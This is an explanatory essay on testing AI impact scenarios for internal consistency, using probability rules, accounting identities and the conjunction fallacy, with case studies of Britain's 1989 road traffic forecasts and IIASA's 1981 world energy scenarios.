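# Checking AI impact scenarios for internal consistency

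## What it means for a scenario to contradict itself

An AI impact scenario describes how artificial intelligence might change jobs, economic growth or scientific research over a period of years. Economists, companies, governments and forecasting groups write them to plan investment, prepare policy or warn of danger. A scenario is internally consistent if all its parts can be true together. A tester can check this without knowing the future, by working out whether the scenario's own numbers and events could all occur in the same world. The methods come from probability theory, national accounting, economics and the practice of asking outsiders to look for flaws in a plan before anyone relies on it.

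In an invented scenario, AI takes over much of a country's office work between 2027 and 2035. Employment falls by 20 percent, output per worker doubles, and total output rises by 10 percent. Each claim looks possible by itself. But total output equals the number of workers times output per worker (labour productivity), so any two of the claims determine the third. If employment falls by 20 percent and output per worker doubles, total output rises by 60 percent (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). For total output to rise by only 10 percent with the same fall in employment, output per worker would have to rise by 37.5 percent. The three claims cannot all be true, though we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which is wrong.

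### Forecasts, scenarios and accuracy

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, usually with a probability or a range. A scenario is a connected account of one possible future, and it may carry no probability. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations climate science panel, defines scenarios as coherent, internally consistent and plausible descriptions of a possible future, and separates them from forecasts because they have no "ascribed likelihoods". *Scenario*, a glossary entry from EFRAG, which drafts the European Union's sustainability reporting standards, gives companies nearly the same definition. According to the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a description of the future becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely".

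Attaching a probability to an AI scenario gives critics more to check. Without one, the scenario cannot violate the rules of probability, although its quantities still have to add up. Once its author calls it likely, or gives it a 40 percent chance, that probability has to be consistent with everything else the author believes. "Most likely" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the most likely of ten scenarios may have a 15 percent chance.

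A scenario can be consistent without being accurate. Changing the last number in the opening scenario from 10 percent to 60 removes the contradiction, but 2035 may still look nothing like the scenario. The original version, though contradictory, may be exactly right that employment will fall by 20 percent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents several published growth scenarios, from a modest path of 2.19 percent growth a year to one that reaches 18 percent. After ten years, an economy would be about a quarter larger at the lower rate and more than five times as large at the higher rate. Each of these paths may be consistent, but at most one can come true.

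Probabilities, like scenarios, can be judged for both accuracy and internal consistency. Internal consistency among probabilities is called coherence. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, illustrate the difference with London weather. A forecast of a 10 percent chance of rain in December is badly misleading, but it doesn't contradict itself. A forecaster who thinks rain and snow together are more probable than rain has made an error that we can detect without weather records.

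### Four ways to check

Probability rules are the easiest check to apply. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 40 percent chance on a candidate winning by at least 1 percent and a 50 percent chance on the same candidate winning by at least 5 percent. Every win by at least 5 percent is also a win by at least 1 percent, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The probabilities of an outcome and its opposite must also add up to 100 percent. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) describes a language model that gives a startup a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure, which leaves 15 percent unaccounted for. The law of total probability ties a forecast to its conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens.

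Accounting checks use equations that are true by definition, which economists call accounting identities. The opening scenario violated one of these. Many of them connect a stock, which is an amount at a moment, with a flow, which is an amount per period. If a country has 10 million AI chips installed in January, adds 4 million during the year and scraps 1 million, it has 13 million in December. A scenario with those flows but 20 million chips at the end of the year contradicts itself, because 7 million chips are unaccounted for. Similar arithmetic applies to money, since one party's spending is another's income.

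General equilibrium is a state in which prices, wages and quantities in all markets are compatible with one another. A scenario can pass every accounting test and still contain a wage that no employer would pay. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms staffed by people, by AI or by both, includes a special case in which all-human and all-AI firms compete side by side and neither makes a profit. In that case, the wage divided by the cost of a unit of AI must equal a person's output divided by that unit's output. If the AI costs 20 dollars an hour and a person produces one and a half times as much, the wage is 30 dollars. If the cost of AI drops to 2 dollars and nothing else changes, the wage must fall to 3 dollars. A scenario with 2-dollar AI, 30-dollar wages and thriving all-human firms therefore needs further explanation.

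This kind of check may also weaken a conclusion without overturning it. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate too much because each one ignores how its layoffs reduce spending at the others. Obvious objections are that wages would fall or that owners would spend their profits. Adding these responses to the model reduces the excess automation but, under plausible assumptions, does not eliminate it.

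A red team is a group of people asked to find what is wrong with a plan or forecast, including problems that depend on numbers its author left out. Suppose AI agents in a scenario draft a million contracts a day, a lawyer checks each one, and the country has 5,000 lawyers doing this work. No equation in the scenario fails, but a red-teamer asks how long a check takes. At 15 minutes each, the checks need 250,000 hours a day, which would take 31,250 lawyers working eight-hour days, over six times as many as the scenario has.

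### The conjunction rule

Violations of the conjunction rule are unusually easy to miss in scenarios. The rule states that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every world in which both happen is also a world in which A happens. This is true whether or not the events influence each other.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break the rule that two statements can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone. They gave 142 Canadian undergraduates a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then chose the more probable of two statements: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About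 85 percent chose the second.

The students' answer would be excusable if they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 students to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57 percent made the error. Asked which statement they would bet on to win 10 dollars, 56 percent of a further group chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, since 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got the rating version wrong.

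The experiments closest to AI scenarios concerned real future events. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates about events in 1983, and that July they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. In each experiment, one group estimated the probability of an outcome, and another estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a cause. Both times the average estimate (geometric mean) was higher for the outcome with the cause, although that combination cannot be more probable than the outcome alone.

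| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Flood in North America drowning over 1,000 people: 2.2% | California earthquake causing such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and the drop: 0.36% |

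Different people saw each version, so no individual forecaster contradicted themselves, but the two averages cannot both be sound. The mistake may have been the 0.14 percent, if the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a route to the rupture that the first group had overlooked. People also make the error when they see both options. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg, supposing that he reached the next Wimbledon final. About 72 percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

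The Linda result is solid, but not every vivid story triggers the conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it, and they warned that the error rates do not measure how often it occurs elsewhere. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports tests that the opposing sides in the dispute over the Linda problem agreed on in advance and ran with an arbiter. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 1,032 people, who estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 18.8 for feminist bank tellers and 9.9 for bank tellers. A parallel story about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, produced no such effect, with averages of 15.2 for Republican artists and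 18.4 for Republicans.

Language models also break the rule. Imannezhad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which older models such as GPT-3 often made this error and sometimes did worse than people, while GPT-4 made fewer such errors. For their own comparison, they used the answers of 553 Americans who had judged the 2020 presidential race in several states shortly before the vote, and asked GPT-5 the same questions with matching personal profiles. At least one violation appeared in 58.5 percent of the people's conjunction judgments and in 18.8 percent of GPT-5's.

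### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman traced the error partly to causal links. When 115 students compared "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with the same statement plus "and he is over 55 years old", 58 percent thought the longer one was more probable. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr. G., the figure fell to 29 percent. A cause makes an outcome easier to picture, and people seem to judge how strongly the two are linked instead of how often both happen.

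The claim "AI causes mass unemployment by 2032" has a fuller version, in which a price war in 2029 makes AI agents nearly free, banks dismiss half their clerks, and mass unemployment follows by 2032. The fuller version is a better story, but it is less probable because it excludes every other route to the same result. If the price-war route has a 4 percent chance and all the other routes together have 6 percent, the bare claim has a 10 percent chance and the detailed one has 4 percent. Detail can mislead language models too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that irrelevant details could make models' forecasts ten times as incoherent, measured by the sure profit a bettor could extract from them.

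Detail can still be useful. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation may be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 percent, although the wider range is more likely to prove right. Detailed scenarios can also stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, and give critics specific claims to check. Detail becomes a problem when people judge a scenario's probability by how vivid it is.

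### Five steps at 80 percent

Suppose a scenario of mass office layoffs needs five things to happen: AI agents learn to do routine programming, AI companies use them to speed up research, the research yields agents that can do office work, firms adopt these agents, and the firms then cut staff. The author gives each step an 80 percent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, though many readers would guess something closer to 80.

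Independence is a strong assumption here, since the later steps are probably more likely to succeed if the early ones do. The multiplication should use the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each later one has a 90 percent chance on that basis, the total is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 52 percent. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the total is 80 percent. It can also be zero, if exactly one of the five steps always fails and each is equally likely to be the one. Five steps with an 80 percent chance each are therefore compatible with any total from 0 to 80 percent, and only a higher total would violate the conjunction rule.

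Neglecting this leads to an error opposite to the one in the Linda problem. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, his chance of surviving all six would be under 2 percent, but he won. According to an online discussion of the *multiple stage fallacy*, a motivated sceptic can always list more stages, and people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to persuade this way. On its estimate, the market price of about 75 percent for Trump's nomination in late March 2016 reflected roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. A long chain of steps is a reason to ask for the conditional probabilities, but it does not by itself refute a scenario.

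### Fatal and repairable contradictions

A contradiction is fatal when the claims, as worded, break an accounting identity or a rule of probability. No added fact can reconcile them, so the author has to change at least one. A contradiction is repairable when the claims would be consistent under some assumption the author has not stated. If each step of the five-step scenario has an 80 percent chance, giving the whole scenario an 85 percent chance is a fatal contradiction, because a scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step. A 52 percent chance looks too high to anyone who multiplies the five 80 percent figures, but the author can repair it by stating the chance of each step given the earlier ones.

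The kind of contradiction a critic faces can depend on definitions. The contradiction in the opening scenario is fatal if all three numbers describe the whole economy. Suppose the author replies that output per worker doubled only in offices. Say there were 100 workers who each produced one unit, and half of them worked in offices. Office jobs fall from 50 to 30, and the remaining office workers produce 60 units. The other 50 workers still produce 50. That makes 80 workers and 110 units, so employment is down 20 percent and output is up 10 percent, as the author wrote. But the author now has to defend a 40 percent fall in office employment and a rise of only 20 percent in office output.

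A scenario often repairs a contradiction in its prices and wages by assuming a law or a habit. Wages of 30 dollars can persist alongside 2-dollar AI if the law requires a human signature, or if customers will pay extra for a person. The scenario then depends on that law or preference lasting, which readers can dispute. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) carefully repairs a different gap, which is where a foreign AI owner's profits go. In the closed version of the model, the owner reinvests them in the country. An added setting lets the owner take a share of them abroad, so the paper now reports the shift in ownership as a range instead of a single upper bound.

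A fatal contradiction undermines some conclusions more than others. The opening scenario can still support the argument that office workers need retraining, which holds whether output ends at 110 or at 160. But a finance ministry may need to know the correct figure to work out whether taxes will cover the cost of supporting a fifth of the former workforce.

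## Britain's 1989 road traffic forecasts

Britain's Department of Transport published a real example of an inconsistent scenario in its 1989 National Road Traffic Forecasts. The department projected more traffic than the roads in the government's plans could comfortably carry, and its method did not account for congestion limiting that traffic.

### How the department made the forecasts

The minister Peter Bottomley described the method in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1988). Officials estimated how traffic had changed with national income (GDP), fuel prices and people's changing habits, then projected it forward under high and low assumptions about income and fuel prices. Much of the effect of income came through car ownership, since more people buy cars as they get richer. The 1989 forecasts also assumed that the population would grow by only 4.9 percent over 37 years, according to *Opening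 out and closing down* (Lyons and Marsden, 2019).

The department projected that traffic, measured in vehicle miles, would grow by 83 to 142 percent from 1988 to 2025, or 1.6 to 2.4 percent a year. Hansard (1990) confirms the range for total growth. Commercial Motor's *The volume of traffic on British roads may grow* (1989) reported high figures of 215 percent for vans and 141 percent for lorries.

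These rates looked cautious in 1989. Annual figures in Hansard (1989) show that traffic grew by about 27 percent over the five years from 1984 to 1988, whereas the department's high forecast implied 16 percent. At that pace, traffic would have grown almost sixfold by 2025. A parliamentary committee had just criticised the department for failing to predict the increase. In May 1989 the transport secretary, Paul Channon, cited the new forecasts when he announced the White Paper *Roads for Prosperity*, which raised the road programme from over £5 billion to over £12 billion.

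### Fitting the traffic onto the roads

Channon told the Commons that the motorways and trunk roads in the programme carried about 30 percent of all traffic (Hansard, 1989). An encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki gives the most generous description of the programme, that it would have doubled the capacity of the trunk roads. If total traffic in 1988 is 100 units, the trunk roads carried 30 and all other roads 70. With double the capacity, the trunk roads could carry 60 units with no more crowding than in 1988, and the other roads would have to take the rest of the traffic.

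| Units of traffic | 1988 | 2025, low forecast | 2025, high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads | 100 | 183 | 242 |
| Trunk roads, with capacity doubled | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| All other roads | 70 | 123 | 182 |

The other roads would need to carry between 76 and 160 percent more traffic, and the White Paper did not deal with them. The Association of County Councils complained that Channon had done nothing for the 96 percent of roads that local authorities ran. Commercial Motor's *Labour slams road plans* quoted the association as saying that the programme would provide "a better route between traffic jams". RICS's *White paper* (1989), a library summary, puts the programme at some 2,700 miles of new or widened road. That is about 1 percent of the 247,200 miles in the Department for Transport's *Road lengths in Great Britain* for 2025.

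For traffic to reach even the low forecast, drivers would have had to put up with much slower journeys without cutting their mileage, because people want to drive to particular places at particular times and the busiest roads were already congested in 1988. The forecast traffic was not necessarily physically impossible. Many roads had room to spare, particularly at night and in the countryside, so the forecasts did not violate an accounting identity.

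The department could answer that it had forecast demand. In his 1990 answer to Parliament, the minister Robert Atkins called the figures "demand forecasts, not targets". On that reading, the figures show how much traffic there would be if driving stayed as quick as it was in 1988. This removes the contradiction, but the forecasts then describe a country with far more road space than the government planned to build. Ministers also did not keep to that reading. In November 1993, Robert Key called the forecasts the government's "best view of the likely future growth in traffic" (Hansard, 1993).

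Atkins also told Parliament that road improvements would not measurably affect the overall level of demand. If quicker journeys don't attract drivers, slower ones shouldn't deter them, so traffic would keep growing at the same rate even in a permanent jam. Economists would draw this as a vertical demand curve, meaning people buy the same amount at any price.

### Feeding the outcome back into the forecast

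Anyone can test a forecast for this kind of fault by asking whether its outcome would change its own inputs. The tester lists everything the forecaster held constant, including unstated assumptions about things such as journey times. The tester then works out how the forecast outcome would affect each of them and runs the forecast again with the new values. If the answer changes, the original forecast was internally inconsistent, and the tester repeats the calculation until the answer settles.

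The middle of the 1989 forecast range is 112 percent growth, which would take traffic from 100 units in 1988 to 212. Doubling trunk road capacity would let the network carry 130 units at 1988 levels of crowding. Suppose that every 10 percent of extra traffic per unit of capacity makes journeys take 5 percent longer, and that traffic is inversely proportional to the square root of journey time, so that journeys taking 21 percent longer cut traffic by 9 percent. The 5 percent and the square root are both invented.

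With all 212 units on the road, journeys take 32 percent longer, which cuts traffic to 185 units. At 185 units, journeys are only 21 percent longer, so some drivers come back and traffic rises to 193. After a few more rounds, traffic settles at 191 units, where traffic and journey times are consistent with each other, and growth is 91 percent instead of 112.

Without the new roads, the same calculation settles at 179 units. The 12-unit difference is what transport planners call induced traffic, meaning traffic that exists only because the government built the roads.

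### The critics and the change of policy

The transport professor Phil Goodwin and colleagues attacked the policy in *Transport: The New Realism* (1991). According to Melia's *Why Did UK Governments Cut Road Building in the 1990s*, they pointed out that even the enlarged programme could never keep pace with the forecast growth in car use. Goodwin's slides, *Beyond predict and provide*, explain that if capacity cannot grow as fast as traffic, there will be more vehicles on each mile of road and congestion will get worse. New roads only slow this decline, so the government also has to manage demand, for example through pricing or better public transport. The argument assumes the department's forecast is correct and shows that the department's plan would then fail, but it gives no reason to expect less traffic than forecast.

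SACTRA, the government's standing advisory committee on trunk roads, published a report on induced traffic in 1994, when Goodwin was a member. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, traces official knowledge of the effect to 1938, when a government study described London's Great West Road. When the road opened in 1925, it carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. In 1968 the transport ministry estimated that induced traffic on large schemes would add 5 to 25 percent to the normal forecast. In the late 1970s it decided to ignore the effect except in a few cases, such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for that decision.

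The omission makes new roads look more beneficial than they are. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour use a road and the trip takes 30 minutes. Widening the road would cut the trip to 20 minutes if traffic stayed the same, saving 10,000 minutes an hour. But the quicker road attracts 100 more drivers, so the trip takes 22 minutes and the original drivers save only 8,000 minutes. Some of the new drivers would have come for a saving of one minute and others only for the full eight, so planners credit them with half the saving on average, which comes to 400 minutes. The total benefit is 8,400 minutes, 16 percent less than the 10,000 planners would have expected.

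SACTRA concluded that induced traffic was real and that the department should allow for it. The size of the effect is still disputed. Melia reports that the Highways Agency published modest estimates for English roads in 2013, and that critics who reanalysed some of the same data in 2017 found a much larger effect. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute cites David Metz's finding that widening London's M25 motorway increased traffic by up to 23 percent within two to three years without increasing speeds.

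The government published SACTRA's report in December 1994. In Hansard (1994) the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted that traffic might in some cases rise by more than the department usually allowed for, and said that officials were rechecking every national scheme still in planning. He maintained that new roads did not generate many entirely new trips, and found too little evidence for any simple rule linking the time drivers save to the extra distance they travel.

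The November 1994 budget had already cut the road programme, and the 1996 budget cancelled nearly everything the government had not yet committed to. Research was only one cause, since Melia also describes a squeeze on public spending and a mass protest movement against new roads. In 1998, according to *Transformation of transport policy in Great Britain*, a Labour government explicitly abandoned "predict and provide", the approach of forecasting traffic and then building enough road for it. A later government expanded road building again from 2013.

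### Traffic in 2025

Goodwin puts the actual growth in traffic from 1988 to 2025 at 44 percent, about half of the low forecast. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* gives a total of 342.6 billion vehicle miles. The 1989 forecasts implied a total of between about 435 and 576 billion.

The error took years to become obvious. In 1992, after a recession, traffic was only 2 percent below the low forecast, according to a table in Hansard (1993). Checking a forecast against a single year can be misleading. In the same table, a forecast that started from 1968 was 20 percent too high for 1980 but exactly right for 1992.

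Goodwin's figures show that later forecasts were also too high. The rows from 2008 onwards are for England, and the earlier rows are for Great Britain.

| Forecast made in | Period | Low | Central | High | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1988–2025 | 83% | 112% | 142% | 44% |
| 1997 | 1996–2025 | 31% | 52% | 73% | 22% |
| 2008 | 2003–2025 | 24% | 32% | 40% | 11% |
| 2011 | 2010–2025 | 23% | 28% | 34% | 9% |
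| 2013 | 2010–2025 | 12% | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| 2015 | 2015–2025 | 10% | 23% | 32% | 9% |

Goodwin has long criticized the department, but the direction of the errors is not in doubt. The pandemic doesn't explain them, because all of these forecasts were already too high before it began.

### Missing feedback or wrong inputs

The 1997 forecasts help to separate the two causes because they included the feedback from congestion. The department based them on the capacity of the road network at the time (Hansard, *Road Traffic*, 1999). The 1989 forecasts had implied growth of 58 to 94 percent from 1994 to 2025 (Hansard, 1994). At the same yearly rates, traffic would grow by 53 to 86 percent from 1996 to 2025, with a middle value of about 70 percent. The 1997 central forecast for those years was 52 percent, and traffic actually grew by 22 percent. Together, the department's 1997 changes, including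 its treatment of congestion, therefore closed about 18 points of the 48-point gap between the 1989 forecasts and actual growth.

On this rough estimate, the missing feedback accounts for less than half of the error, probably about a third. The share would be smaller if some of the 18 points came from lower assumptions about income, and larger if the 1997 model underestimated how strongly drivers respond to congestion. Either way, most of the overestimate remained after the department fixed the contradiction.

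The department attributes the rest of the error to the Treasury's forecasts of economic growth, which were too optimistic. Goodwin accepts that the true growth figures would have made the traffic forecasts more accurate, but doubts that this is the whole cause or even the main one. Since the early 1990s each new generation of young adults has driven less than the one before, and the average distance travelled by car per person fell between 2002 and 2023. The relationship between income and driving had changed, so correct income figures would still have produced traffic forecasts that were too high. Congestion may partly explain this change too, since the move away from driving was strongest in big cities.

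The error in the population assumption worked in the opposite direction and should have pushed traffic above the forecast. Britain's population has grown by roughly a fifth since 1988, about four times as much as the forecasters assumed. The middle forecast implied that traffic per person would double, but it rose by only about 20 percent. Comparing only total traffic with the forecast therefore makes the 1989 method look better than it was.

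### From one forecast to several scenarios

In 1989 the department defended its forecasts by telling Parliament that they were for long-term growth, not individual years, but they turned out to be least accurate over the long term. By 2015 it conceded that income, costs and population "may not tell the whole story" of recent trends, in a passage quoted in Local Transport Today's *Now we're talking*, but it still insisted that its forecasts were fit for their purpose.

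That year the department replaced its central forecast with a set of scenarios, as Lyons and Marsden describe. In one, the number of trips per person keeps falling, which lowers annual traffic in 2040 by 70 billion vehicle miles. In another, income no longer affects travel as it used to. The 2018 edition added scenarios for electric vehicles. Yet the range between its highest and lowest figures, adjusted for the length of the forecast, was about 40 percent narrower than in 1989, and no official forecast from 1989 to 2018 showed traffic falling.

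Using several scenarios does not by itself supply the missing feedback loop. Goodwin pointed out in *How should we use the road traffic forecasts in practice?* (2018) that the department still described the future before allowing for the effects of new policies and road schemes. The department's guidance now requires planners to test road projects against several scenarios, including one in which people choose to drive less. In the guidance's worked example, that scenario gives one of the two lowest benefit-cost ratios. As of May 2026, Goodwin knew of no road project whose promoters had used that scenario in their application for approval.

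## The IIASA world energy scenarios of 1981

British officials left congestion out of their traffic forecasts. The modellers in IIASA's earlier and much larger study of world energy described how their results would feed back into their assumptions and published a diagram of the loop, but they never ran all of it.

### The study and its two scenarios

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. After the 1973 oil shock, its energy group, led by the German physicist Wolf Häfele, spent seven years studying how the world could supply itself with energy until 2030. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part, according to *Energy in a Finite World* (McDonald, 1981), which summarizes a two-volume report of the same title. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) puts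 the effort at over 225 person-years and the research budget at $6.5 million or more.

The group wrote a high scenario and a low one, which differ mainly in economic growth. In both, the population doubles from 4 billion in 1975 to 8 billion in 2030. World energy use rises from 8.2 terawatts in 1975 (a terawatt is a trillion watts, here averaged over the year) to 35.7 terawatts in 2030 in the high scenario and 22.4 in the low one. Nuclear power supplies about 23 percent of the 2030 total in both. Keepin calculated that this would mean finishing a large nuclear power station every four to six days for 50 years.

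McDonald wrote that the scenarios were not predictions, but Häfele drew "robust conclusions" from them in articles and speeches. According to Wynne's summary in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), Häfele concluded that the world had to start preparing at once for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, and for large solar plants and liquid fuel made from coal.

### A chain of models

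The team divided the world into seven regions and ran the same chain of models for each. They began by assuming rates of population and economic growth. A demand model, MEDEE-2, used these rates, along with details such as the size of homes and the distances people travel, to calculate how much energy each region would need. A supply model, MESSAGE, then found the cheapest way to produce that energy within the team's limits on how fast a region could extract fuel and build power stations. A cost model, IMPACT, worked out the investment, labour and materials that the new supply would require.

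The last step in the design fed back into the first. Heavy spending on energy leaves less money for factories and homes, so the economy may grow more slowly and need less energy. A macroeconomic model, MACRO, could have estimated this effect and revised the growth rates. The team would then have rerun the chain until the numbers stopped changing. McDonald wrote that consistency within each scenario had "required several iterations of the model set".

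### Rebuilding the supply model with a calculator

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models. He took the energy demand as given and tried to reproduce MESSAGE's results from its input data, using only a hand calculator. He started with the cheapest source, used as much of it as the team's limits allowed, and moved on to the next cheapest until he had met the demand.

Keepin did this in most detail for the region containing Western Europe, Japan, Australia and South Africa. In the high scenario, the team had capped the region's coal mining at 550 gigawatts in 1980, 800 in 2000 and 1,000 from 2015. In MESSAGE's output, coal mining equals the cap in all eleven periods. His electricity figures were identical to the high scenario's until 2010 and stayed close afterwards.

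The number of breeder reactors came from an equally simple rule, y(t) = γ × y(t−1) + g, where y is the capacity added each year. The team chose the growth factor γ, the starting amount g and the start date. Once breeders were the cheapest way to fill the remaining demand, MESSAGE added them almost as fast as the rule allowed, so a higher γ would have produced a scenario with more nuclear power.

Leo Schrattenholzer, who worked on the scenarios, explained how this happened in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set* (1984). In the late 1970s many experts doubted that the world could meet its energy demand at all, so the team pushed the supply limits up and the demand projections down until they just overlapped, "leaving very little room for optimization" by the computer.

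Outputs that repeat the inputs do not contradict each other, and the scenarios may well have been consistent. If so, the consistency came from the people who picked the numbers, and running the numbers through MESSAGE added little evidence for the result.

### The link that nobody ran

Keepin found a statement in the 850-page technical volume that the feedback from IMPACT to the demand model existed only "in theory". The team had passed results back and forth only between the demand and supply models, and had done so by hand. The volume describes two adjustments made this way, both for the same region. One raised the share of gas in fossil-fuel heating in 2030 from 60 to 70 percent, and the other cut electricity use in 2030 by 12 percent.

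Every scenario held the cost of Middle Eastern oil constant for 40 years. The team also did not use the pollution limits built into the MESSAGE model, even though coal use grew as much as fivefold.

Wynne distinguished between iterating a model and rerunning it. In an iteration, a fixed rule turns the results of one round into the inputs of the next, so anyone can repeat the process. When modellers rerun a model, they change its inputs by their own judgement until the output satisfies them. Wynne concluded that the IIASA team had rerun its models and had not documented how.

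### A small change in costs

MESSAGE always selects the cheapest source, so a small cost advantage can determine the whole mix. In the study, an ordinary reactor produced electricity for 136 dollars per kilowatt-year and a breeder for 143. When a region ran out of cheap uranium, the cost for ordinary reactors rose to 146 dollars. This happened in 2005 in the region that included Western Europe and Japan. Breeders were then 2 percent cheaper, so MESSAGE added them as quickly as possible and phased out ordinary reactors.

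The date of the jump depended on a guess about how much of the uranium was cheap. For Latin America, the team put only 1.6 percent of the available uranium in the cheap category. Keepin calculated that with 8.7 percent in that category, the jump in the low scenario would come after 2030 and the region would build no breeders.

His best-known test used the low scenario for the United States and Canada. He raised the cost of nuclear power by 16 percent and the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7 percent. Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 fell from 77 percent to zero, and coal's share rose from 8 percent to 85. A 16 percent error in relative costs was quite possible. By 1982 the real costs of nuclear and coal-fired electricity were both more than double the study's figures, and construction costs were rising faster for nuclear plants than for coal plants in most countries.

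Keepin and Wynne published a joint account in *Nature* in 1984.

### How well the reply holds up

Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner defended the study in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They found a real fault in Keepin's 7 percent coal figure, which compared totals over the whole 50 years. For 2030 itself, Keepin had raised the limit from 2,000 to 2,788 gigawatts, or 39 percent. They ran both versions through MESSAGE. The table gives shares of North American electricity in 2030, with hydroelectric power supplying the remainder.

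| Calculation | Nuclear cost | Coal limit in 2030 | Coal share | Nuclear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original low scenario | unchanged | unchanged | 8% | 77% |
| Häfele and Rogner, coal limit up 7% | up 16% | up 7% | 60% | 25% |
| Häfele and Rogner, Keepin's coal limit | up 16% | up 39% | 82% | 3% |
| Keepin, by hand | up 16% | up 39% | 85% | 0% |

The reruns correct Keepin's numbers and support his conclusion. With the smaller change in the coal limit, a 16 percent rise in nuclear costs still cut nuclear output by two-thirds and breeder output by 88 percent. Häfele and Rogner correctly stressed that nuclear power had not vanished. They added that everyone in the field knows this type of model switches from one solution to another at the slightest cost advantage, which is a good reason not to call its results robust.

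They also denied that the breeder's narrow cost advantage was an accident of the model. They argued that a world relying on ordinary reactors would run short of uranium around 2020 or 2030, so breeders would eventually have to take over. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the same uncertain uranium estimates and on nuclear power growing as much as the scenarios assumed.

Häfele and Rogner were right that the technical volume did not claim a formally closed loop, since it stated that the team had not used MACRO. The shorter summary, which IIASA distributed widely, gave a different impression. McDonald reported that the team had revised its economic growth rates several times to fit the energy results, so there was some feedback. The team made these revisions by judgement, which Häfele and Rogner considered a virtue. Judgement can produce a consistent scenario, but outsiders cannot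 check it unless the modellers record what they changed and why.

They left the loop open on the grounds that the energy sector is too small to have a measurable effect on the whole economy, borrowing the economist Alan Manne's comparison of a rabbit and an elephant. This argument is more convincing for rich countries than for poor ones. In the high scenario, according to a table they reprinted from the study, energy payments as a share of national income rise by 24 percent in North America between 1975 and 2030. The share roughly triples in the four developing regions, and grows almost fourfold in the one containing most of Africa and South Asia. The omitted feedback could have been large for those regions.

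Häfele and Rogner made a stronger case when they defended the models as a form of bookkeeping. Keepin had earlier suggested that coal could replace nuclear power in the region that included Western Europe and Japan if nuclear costs rose a little. Häfele and Rogner replied that mining and imports there had already reached their limits, so no more coal was available. The models could therefore reveal when a scenario used more fuel than the limits allowed, but they could not show that the limits were right.

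### Energy use since 1981

Schrattenholzer (1993) reports in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* that the low scenario came closest to actual energy use up to 1990. His regional figures for 2020 add up to the equivalent of 13.4 billion tonnes of oil in the low scenario and 19.9 billion in the high one. The world used roughly 13 to 14 billion tonnes in 2020, though the pandemic reduced consumption that year.

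The team got the mix of sources badly wrong. Schrattenholzer called nuclear power the low scenario's biggest miss. For 2020, the scenario had at least three times as much nuclear power as energy analysts' middle projection in 1992. Nuclear power now supplies about 5 percent of the world's energy and has no prospect of reaching 23 percent by 2030. The sensitivity tests had revealed this weakness years earlier, although they could not show which way the error would go. They did not test total demand, which Keepin had taken as given.

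The low scenario also conflicted with another part of the study, in which IIASA researchers had fitted curves to a century of data on how one fuel replaces another. As Schrattenholzer noted, these curves suggested that nuclear power had been growing faster than any earlier energy source and that natural gas might one day supply more than half of the world's energy. The low scenario extended the nuclear boom and gave gas a small role. A reader in 1981 could have spotted the conflict by comparing two chapters.

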